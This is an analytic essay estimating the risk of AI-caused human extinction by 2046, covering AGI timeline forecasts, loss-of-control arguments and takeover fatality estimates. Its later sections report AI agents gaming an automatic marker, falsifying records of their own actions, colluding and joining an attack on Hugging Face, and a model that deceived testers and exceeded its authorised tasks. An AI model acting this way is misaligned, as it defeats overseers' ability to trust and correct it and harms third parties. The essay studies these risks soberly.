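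Even within one class, the answer depends on what we count. About half of very large animal species died out after humans arrived, which suggests a risk of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven don't seem to have wiped out any other species. Dividing by eight gives about 6%. If we count all 450 or so primate species instead, we get 0.1%. As Carlsmith points out, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

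The figure for inventions has a similar problem. Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that gives a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* harmless inventions. If we group past inventions into seven broad categories, the risk is about 6%. If we list 80 separate inventions, it is about 0.6%, although the history is the same in both cases.

He gives the most weight to the class of intelligent species, followed by other extinction threats. His 50-year estimate is about 4% using an ordinary average of the classes, but only 0.03% using a geometric mean. The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks any of the classes might be the correct comparison and has set the weights to reflect how likely each one is. But most of that average comes from the classes with high figures, so it depends heavily on the weights they are given.

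Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we at least learn which comparison someone needs to reach a high or low number. His table gives several per cent only if one compares AGI to a new species, a dangerous invention or a defective product, and a few thousandths of 1% only if one compares it to asteroids and similar threats.

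Neither comparison is very close. Unlike an asteroid, an AGI might make plans and resist attempts to stop it. But people would design an AGI and could test it before release and control its power supply, while mammoths had no such control over humans. To judge how much these differences matter, we have to consider whether people could keep control of an AGI and whether they would survive if they lost control, which are the same questions we have to answer in the steps.

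## Whether AGI will arrive within 20 years

Published forecasts imply chances from about 20% to over 90% that someone will build AGI by the end of 2046. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different things. Hardly any forecaster is certain that nobody will build AGI by then, which would be enough on its own to put the risk at zero.

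### From a median year to a probability for 2046

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, experts gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

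These dates apply only to futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the chance for any given year is

P(AGI by that year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by that year | AGI before 2100).

The panel's answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance by the end of 2046 is therefore between 20% and 40%, or about 33% if the probability rises evenly between 2039 and 2050. Superforecasters also put the overall chance of AGI at 80%, but their median year for its arrival, if it arrives, was 2047, which implies a chance of just under 40% by the end of 2046.

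The multiplication is only approximate, because each of the panel's numbers is a median, and the product of two medians can differ from the median of the panelists' own products. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 10%, 45% and 90% chance of arriving by 2046. (The third thinks it will come soon or not at all.) The medians are 80% and 45%, which multiply to 36%. But the panelists' own overall chances of AGI by 2046 are 10%, 36% and 18%, so their median is 18%. We would need the individual answers to tell whether the real panel's numbers differ in this way.

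The three dates also don't show how likely AGI is by 2030. Most of the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 could fall in the next five years or in the late 2030s. An earlier AGI would have more time to escape control before the 20 years end.

The panel's definition leaves out some systems that could be dangerous. An AI that a laboratory kept for its own use wouldn't count, and neither would one that cost ten times as much as human workers. Dangerous AGI could therefore exist before most of the panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

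### Other forecasts and their definitions

The 2042 date from AI Impacts' 2024 survey is for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. It implies a chance of over 50% that such machines will exist by 2046. They are harder to achieve than AGI because their tasks include physical work. But as in 2023, researchers gave a much later date for automating every occupation, which implies a chance below 50% by 2046. Portfolio reports that this date was 2098, and that the organisers don't know why the difference is so large.

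Any exact figure for 2046 from these surveys also depends on how analysts interpret the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Such surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

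Metaculus forecasters have been more confident, though their 96% forecast for 2040 was only for AI that matches people in exams. Another Metaculus question, about general AI, includes a test of robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises that question's definition because an AI that could do any office job might fail if robots lag behind, while an AI could pass without being able to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. When 33 superforecasters considered the same definition in 2022, their median chance was only 25% by 2048.

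The AI Futures Project expects AGI soonest. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Halstead put the chance of one arriving at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

An Automated Coder isn't yet AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In three quarters of his simulations, Halstead capped the time from an Automated Coder to AGI at ten years or less. His chance of AGI by January 2045 should therefore be at least three quarters of 80%, or 60%, and it is probably much higher. But he and his colleagues assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who expects governments or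 companies to slow it down should give a lower figure.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Implied chance by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | General AI, Metaculus definition | Under 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work | 20% to 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Just under 40% |
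| AI Impacts, 2024, asked about occupations | Machines that can do every occupation | Under 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2024, asked about tasks | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Over 50% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | AI as good as top experts at cognitive work, with no slowdown | At least 60% |
| Metaculus, 2024 | AI that matches people in graduate exams | Over 96% |

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% said it was impossible. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. This definition is much easier to satisfy than the panel's. The sample is also small, so the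 poll is better evidence of confusion about what "AGI" means than of when AI will be able to replace every professional.

### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon begin with a chart from the testing organisation METR, which records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt them. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability.

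When the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its panel in April 2026, the best 80% horizon on METR's chart was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave an even chance of eight hours by 2028. On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

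A simple extrapolation gives much earlier dates. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from about three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or six months, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over nine doublings, which gives 2029. Even if each doubling took two years, an AI would reach a working year in early 2045, so progress on this measure would have to slow greatly for that to take more than 20 years.

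But an AI with a one-year time horizon wouldn't necessarily be AGI. METR's tasks have clear goals and results that a computer can mark, whereas much real work involves working out the goal and persuading colleagues to agree to it. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lifland and colleagues add that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

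In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI agents succeed only at much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. On OpenAI's own work, the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. If real work is what matters, an AI that can do a year of it by itself is more than three years away. But four months is a short time over which to measure a trend, and Naam has little data from Anthropic because it has published less.

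### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AGI could arrive much sooner if AI does a growing share of the research needed to build it. In surveys about seven months apart, the speedup in coding that Anthropic's staff reported from using AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is an average. The AI Futures Project also thinks employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

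Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used more cautious numbers in August. He assumed that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If AI currently makes programmers only 4% faster, which he treats as a rough lower bound, the date moves to about spring 2030.

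Forecasts based on METR's horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three people chose the assumptions for all three methods, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs. The calculation also assumes that the gain keeps doubling, which a sceptic would dispute.

Writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) modelled a researcher's output as

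U = M^β,

where U is the gain in research output, M is the gain in code produced, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding. With eight times as much code and half the time spent on coding, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project needs a fixed mix of the two, someone who codes eight times as fast finishes only about 1.8 times as many projects. Actual progress could rise by less still, since researchers also need computers on which to run their experiments.

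Controlled experiments have found smaller effects. In METR's study of experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, using AI made them about 20% slower (METR 2026). METR began a larger study that August but considers the results unreliable, because more and more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones who benefit most from AI, so the study likely underestimates the benefit.

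The most important new evidence is METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI progress there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

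Lifland and colleagues had expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to take longer. The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that one would exist before 2029. By 10 November, all of the group's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at under 50%, although he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

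There is reason to be cautious. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so hardly anyone outside can check the conclusion. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR measured progress with the kind of well-specified test that Naam distrusts. It also examined one company at one time, so its findings don't establish that progress has doubled across the industry or that the doubling will last.

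If the doubled pace of progress lasted, 20 years would bring as much progress as 40 years at the old pace, even without further acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI a 33% chance of arriving by 2046 and a 60% chance by 2065. If their forecasts assumed the old pace, they should now give about 60% by 2046. Many of them must have already expected some acceleration, so the right adjustment is probably smaller.

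### LeCun's and Mitchell's doubts

Yann LeCun thinks that language models have fundamental limitations and won't lead to human-level AI. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extrapolate from today's systems. Many researchers partly agree with him, and in the Cybernews poll, 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. But according to Steven Byrnes's *Munk AI debate*, LeCun thought in 2023 that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years through other methods, including his own. That range ends in 2043, so his view of language models doesn't lower the chance of AGI by 2046 very much.

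According to Byrnes, Melanie Mitchell thought that language models were a dead end, that LeCun's research would fail too, and that AI capable of threatening humanity would "absolutely not happen in the foreseeable future". She didn't say how many years that covered.

Byrnes replies that nobody should be 99% sure that AGI is more than 30 years away, or that it will arrive within 30 years. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was an obscure corner of the field, and people boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He agrees with Mitchell that language models won't lead to AGI, but says other researchers are working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and learning through a body. He also counts 30 years as the foreseeable future, since people plan that far ahead for retirement, infrastructure and climate change.

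Byrnes's reply is a convincing argument against near-certainty that AGI is far off, but it doesn't show that AGI is likely soon. Having several designs for fusion power hasn't made any of them succeed, despite decades of work. Someone who was 97% sure that AGI is more than 30 years away would satisfy Byrnes and still give it only a 3% chance of arriving sooner. To justify a much higher figure, we need evidence that researchers are overcoming the obstacles, and there is more of it now than in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI results on benchmarks have outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. This makes Mitchell's confidence harder to defend, though she may still be right about what AI lacks.

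### How much of the disagreement is about timing

The lowest and highest forecasts in the table differ by a factor of about five, partly because they define AGI differently. A 10% risk of extinction is 100,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million risk. On a logarithmic scale, disagreement about when AGI will arrive can therefore explain about a seventh of the gap between those two risks.

Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 10% and the chance of AGI by 2046 at 80%. If she halves the chance of AGI and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 5%. She would have to lower the chance of AGI to about 3% to bring the risk down to 0.4%, and to one in 125,000 to bring it down to one in a million. No forecast here is close to one in 125,000.

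Timing matters somewhat more if an AGI would take years to escape control and kill everyone. If that took seven years, AGI would have to arrive by the end of 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 20% chance of AGI by then and about a 33% chance by 2046, so the delay would lower the risk by about two fifths.

Even a sceptic who is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive by 2046 can't call the risk negligible for that reason alone. If she agrees with the person in the example about everything after AGI arrives, her estimate of the overall risk is 0.125%, or 10 million expected deaths. To reach a much lower estimate, she has to argue that people would keep control of an AGI or survive losing control.

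## Whether humans would lose control of it

News reports often use "loss of control" for something much milder than an AGI that people can no longer correct or stop. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), in July 2026 the Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds, recorded more than 300 reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. That was almost double the number in June. But a user can normally close a program that ignores her, and reports increase when more people use AI agents or when journalists look for incidents.

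Paul Christiano's definition of an AI takeover is closer to what matters here. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as telling a Toronto audience in November that AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He calls any such number a subjective opinion.

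His 15% already allows for the possibility that sufficiently powerful AI won't arrive within three years. If he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving by then, he would be putting the chance that humans lose control of it once it exists at 30%.

### Why good behaviour needn't mean good aims

Developers might train a system to repair faulty programs, using an automatic marker that awards a point whenever the repaired program passes a set of checks. The result might be a system that tries to repair programs or one that tries to get points. As long as repairing the program is the only way to get a point, the two behave identically, so the developers can't tell from the points which one they have. If there is also a way to fool the marker, the system that tries to get points will get more of them, and training strengthens whatever earned them.

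In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue that today's methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. They add that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly.

A penalty can have this effect because it applies only when the marker notices the cheating. Suppose honest work passes a hard task 30% of the time, and cheating passes unless the marker catches it, in which case it fails with no further penalty. Cheating is then more likely to pass than honest work unless the marker catches at least 70% of it. On an easy task that honest work passes 95% of the time, catching 5% is enough to remove that advantage. On an impossible task, honest work never passes, so cheating has the advantage if it ever works. Developers can penalize cheating more harshly than an ordinary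 failure, which makes it less attractive but also increases the reward for hiding it.

None of this gives an AI a reason to overthrow a government. A system that aims only to pass a ten-minute test has little use for power that would take a year to acquire. The danger comes from longer-range aims, because an AI can usually achieve more of them if it stays switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Companies want AI that can manage projects lasting months, and training it for such projects may produce longer-range aims. Someone who expects AI to keep pursuing only its immediate task has a good reason to worry less.

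### Intelligence without human drives

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes gives a reason to expect misalignment that doesn't depend on faulty marking. He and Richards agree that the cortex runs a learning algorithm, which adjusts itself during a person's life to reduce one or more measures of error, called loss functions. Byrnes estimates that well over 90% of the human brain's volume is devoted to this kind of learning. Our genes more or less fix the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, and he thinks it provides our innate drives, including those behind friendship and envy.

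If researchers copied the learning part, they could build a machine that learns as well as a person, but it wouldn't have human motives unless they also gave it human drives. Byrnes compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess when rewarded for winning. With a different reward, it would learn to play suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces, just as well.

Researchers could give such a machine any drives they liked, but Byrnes worries that nobody knows which drives would make it want people to flourish, or even keep it from wanting to exterminate them. Researchers can't copy human kindness either, because neuroscientists haven't worked out how the brain produces it.

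A commenter objected that a system's architecture matters much more than its loss function, since some designs would be dangerous with any reward and others would never destroy the world. Byrnes replied that it is easy to make a system harmless by making it weak. He said that anyone who knew how to make a harmless system powerful enough to count as AGI would have solved the whole problem, and he doubted that the commenter had.

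Byrnes is right that kindness doesn't come automatically with intelligence. But a machine without human drives needn't be hostile, and researchers might find suitable drives by experimenting on weaker machines first. His argument applies most directly to an AI that learns from its own experience, as a brain does. Today's language models start by learning from human writing, and Byrnes doesn't expect them to become AGI. If he is wrong, his argument applies less to the AGI we would get.

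### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun agrees that intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine want to dominate anyone. He proposes building in the right objectives from the start. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches a machine that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses the ones that should cause it the least discomfort in the long run. Its Intrinsic Cost module expresses discomfort as a single number, which might rise when the battery runs low or the machine suffers damage, and fall when it explores something new, receives praise, or sees joy in the people around it. LeCun wants the module to be hard-wired so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour by changing its own objectives.

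In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes says that LeCun's confidence in this plan is probably the biggest reason they disagree about the risk. He sets out his objections to it in Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

He first objects that some of the built-in drives would give the machine reasons to escape control. If it wants a full battery and suspects that people might not recharge it, it will want a way to recharge itself without permission. Pain and curiosity have similar effects, because people might hurt the machine or give it nothing interesting to do. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem. The machine may need curiosity to learn, and even a wish to design better solar cells would give it a reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown.

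Treating the machine well might not be enough either. People also feel hunger and pain, and most are decent colleagues, but Byrnes thinks they are decent because they have other drives, such as kindness. A sociopath may cooperate with someone who treats him kindly, but only while cooperating is useful to him.

His second objection is that the social drives probably wouldn't work. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guessed at the details. In his version, people watch video from the machine's cameras and rate whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain, or praising the machine. A neural network learns to predict their ratings, and the designers then freeze this network inside the Intrinsic Cost module. The machine could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, so that they kept thanking it.

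The network would have to judge situations unlike any that people had rated, and the machine would have to estimate the long-term discomfort from plans unlike any it had tried. Both kinds of judgement will sometimes be wrong, and a machine that searches for the best score will tend to find the mistakes. Suppose the network judges 999 plans out of 1,000 correctly but gives one terrible plan the highest score. A machine that picks the highest-scoring plan would choose the terrible one every time, while a machine that picks at random would choose it once in 1,000 times.

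LeCun could fairly reply that the paper was a sketch and that every other part of the design is unfinished too. Byrnes anticipates this reply. He says that if someone proposed to breed a new intelligent species, and wrote only a few sentences about how it would come to care about people, we would want that part settled before the work continued. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the design that might fix the problems. Byrnes could accept this, because he says the problem hasn't been solved, not that it can't be.

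His objections show that LeCun's paper doesn't contain a working plan for safe AGI, though LeCun or somebody else may still have one by the time it is needed. They also weaken LeCun's argument that good people will use powerful AI to stop bad people's AI, since this requires someone to know how to make powerful AI that does what good people want.

### Norms learned from human writing

With language models, developers might not have to specify kindness in a formula. The models first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, in which people mostly take it for granted that murder is wrong and that one should keep promises. Developers then only have to bring out the decent character that the model can already imitate. On this view, we should expect an AGI built from a language model to have something like human norms.

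Byrnes argues in *Munk AI debate* that "common sense" covers two different things, knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowing that it's wrong to murder your friend and take his belongings. An intelligent sociopath knows both but doesn't care about the second. Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent this and find new ideas for doing so.

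The comparison with sociopaths may be too pessimistic for language models. A model that imitates people learns how they act as well as what they say is right, and most people don't murder their friends. But human writing also describes plenty of cheats, and later training can reward a model for acting like one. To find out which influence is stronger, we need to test models on tasks where following a norm would lower their score.

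### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI's test of hacking ability that July provided such a case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

In a test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given these began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

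The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marker worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, so they weren't primarily trying to steal them, but they wrongly believed that the marker would also check whether they had got the answers legitimately. They experimented with falsifying records of their own actions for the same reason. Summarising the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

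We would expect this from systems that learned in training to seek high scores. It is much less like an attempt to take power, since the agents showed no sign of trying to run Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that were in the group before the attack and still active during it, over 90% took part. One agent called the activity malicious and refused, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum version of the report. Knowing that the attack violated a norm evidently did not stop most of the others, as Byrnes would have predicted.

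But the agents also behaved generously towards one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group, and many were inclined to help their "peers" even when they gained nothing. Loyalty and self-sacrifice are human norms too, so learning from human writing may give AI human-like motives without making it care more about people than about other AI systems.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She had expected a few agents acting separately. Christiano and Wiblin think the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

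A commenter on Cotra's essay offers the milder explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped. This is probably true, but it isn't very reassuring, because the usual argument for expecting AI to resist shutdown is also that resisting would help it complete a task. The disagreement is about whether future systems will have goals large enough to make taking control useful.

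The investigation can't settle that because it didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

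Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but the agents continued to compromise parts of OpenAI's own systems after that. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Russell says that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure. He is right to call this a loss of control, but people could still reverse it.

### Safety tests before and after

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports one improvement, that the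 model gave up less often when a task became hard.

People on both sides can cite this decision. A more persistent model was less honest, which suggests that alignment doesn't automatically improve with capability. But OpenAI noticed the problem and delayed a valuable product because of it. The trend is also mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, claims that it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found it better at staying within its authorised scope.

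Anthropic's assessments that summer were also reassuring. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A month later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and noted that Anthropic had also rated Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as very low risk.

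Such ratings are better evidence about companies' current models than about AGI. A model can pose little risk because it has good aims or because it is too weak to do much harm, and only the first reason is likely to still apply to more capable models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that an earlier "very low" verdict was more confident than the tests justified, but stresses that this doesn't mean the model was unsafe.

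Good test results also mean less if a model can tell that it is being tested. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably good at this, which raises the concern that it behaves well only to pass. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that a misaligned model could pass many of OpenAI's published tests without faking good behaviour. The tests still have some value, since they revealed problems with GPT-6.1 Astra.

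Axios reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control of AI. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July incident suggests that agents are improving at some of these. But the report's finding is compatible with a high estimate of the risk by 2046, because hardly anyone who gives a high estimate thinks today's systems could take over.

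Researchers also have time to find better methods. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The overall odds could still be better than even. Three approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works, if their outcomes were independent. In practice they may share a weakness, such as relying on tests that a clever model can recognise.

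### How far this should move an estimate

Call control "hard" if the methods people are likely to have when AGI arrives would probably fail to keep it under control, and "easy" otherwise. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance to control being hard before July 2026, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks that an incident like the Hugging Face attack had an 80% chance of happening by then if control is hard and a 40% chance if it is easy. The incident is twice as likely if control is hard, so Bayes' rule doubles her odds:

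(1/9) × (0.8/0.4) = 2/9.

Odds of 2 to 9 are a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

Among 1,000 hypothetical worlds like ours, control is hard in 100, and 80 of those have had such an incident. Control is easy in the other 900, and 360 of those have had one. If all we know is that ours is one of the 440 worlds with an incident, the chance that control is hard in ours is 80 in 440, or about 18%.

If no such incident had happened, the same assumptions would have lowered her estimate to about 3.6%.

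Her estimate of the chance that people lose control of AGI rises by less than her estimate of the chance that control is hard. If people would lose control 70% of the time when control is hard and 5% of the time when it is easy, her overall estimate rises from 11.5% to about 17%. If she changes nothing else, her estimate of the chance of extinction also rises by a little under half.

Safety assessments can bring her estimate back down. Suppose a "very low" rating for the latest model is 90% likely if control is easy and 80% likely if it is hard, because current models are too weak to show the difference. That rating would lower her estimate from 18% to about 16.5%. The International AI Safety Report's finding should hardly change her estimate, since she would expect it whether control is easy or hard.

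The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but people disagree about the factor of two, which depends on how surprising the incident would be if control were easy. A sceptic can say it wasn't surprising at all. OpenAI told agents to practise hacking, gave some of them impossible tasks and failed to isolate them properly, and Heidy Khlaaf thinks basic engineering would have prevented the attack. Someone more worried can reply that poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them cooperated in an attack they recognised as wrong.

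| Chance of such an incident if control is hard | Chance if control is easy | Factor | New estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

Nobody can look these percentages up, and hardly anyone wrote theirs down before July. Even if both sides agreed on the factor, they could still disagree about the risk, because a factor of two would raise an initial estimate of one in 1,000 only to about one in 500.

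Treating every incident as separate evidence would raise the estimate too much. Five incidents that each doubled the odds would multiply them by 32, taking the estimate from 10% to 78%. But incidents at one company may have the same cause, and after the first, the next is less surprising on either view. Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this came from training the model to resist malicious instructions. If so, the case is mainly evidence about that training method, and should move the estimate less than a similar case at a company that trains its models differently.

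If the main cause of the behaviour seen in July was a badly designed test, such behaviour should become rare once companies remove impossible tasks and isolate their agents properly. If the main cause was training that rewards high scores, the behaviour should keep returning in new forms as models improve, even in well-designed tests.

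## Whether losing control would kill everyone

An AI could take permanent control of the world and leave most people alive, so people who agree on the chance of losing control can still disagree greatly about the chance that everyone dies.

Much of the literature doesn't separate losing control of AI from human extinction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper, uses "takeover catastrophe" to mean either extinction or humanity losing control over its future. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, collects 14 arguments that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, and summarises their conclusion as "extinction or catastrophic harm". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which an uncontrolled superintelligence would "almost certainly" end civilisation but only "likely" end all human life.

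### An estimate of deaths after a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power on Earth. He expects about half of all people to die on average, and gives a 25% chance that everyone does. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

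He considers three reasons why AIs in power might kill people.

| Cause | How people would die | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | The AIs' factories and power plants make the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| Taking or keeping power | The AIs kill people who might resist | 5% |
| Hostile aims | The AIs want something that involves killing people | 4% |

These add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, so on average he expects about half of all people to die.

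The largest risk in his table is that the AIs would eventually use up whatever we need to live. This could happen without any hostility toward us, if they wanted to build as much as possible and didn't care about people at all. But he thinks they could spare us by giving up well under a billionth of everything they would ever have. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and they could go on to use the resources of other galaxies for billions of years.

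So the AIs would need to care about us only very slightly. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep us alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. They might be in too much of a hurry, be racing other AIs that won't wait, or never get round to such a minor task. The chance that a slight motive exists and saves us is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. He raises this to about 75% because the AIs might care about us a good deal, or might not want to expand quickly. He estimates that most people die in the remaining 25% of cases, and that everyone does in 15%.

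Much of this optimism rests on the possibility that aliens would reward the AIs for having kept us alive. In his estimate, this kind of trade accounts for about 60% of the chance that the AIs have a motive to spare us, and the AIs' own concern for us accounts for only 40%. He includes trade with aliens that the AIs never meet and whose wishes they can only predict, which is called acausal trade.

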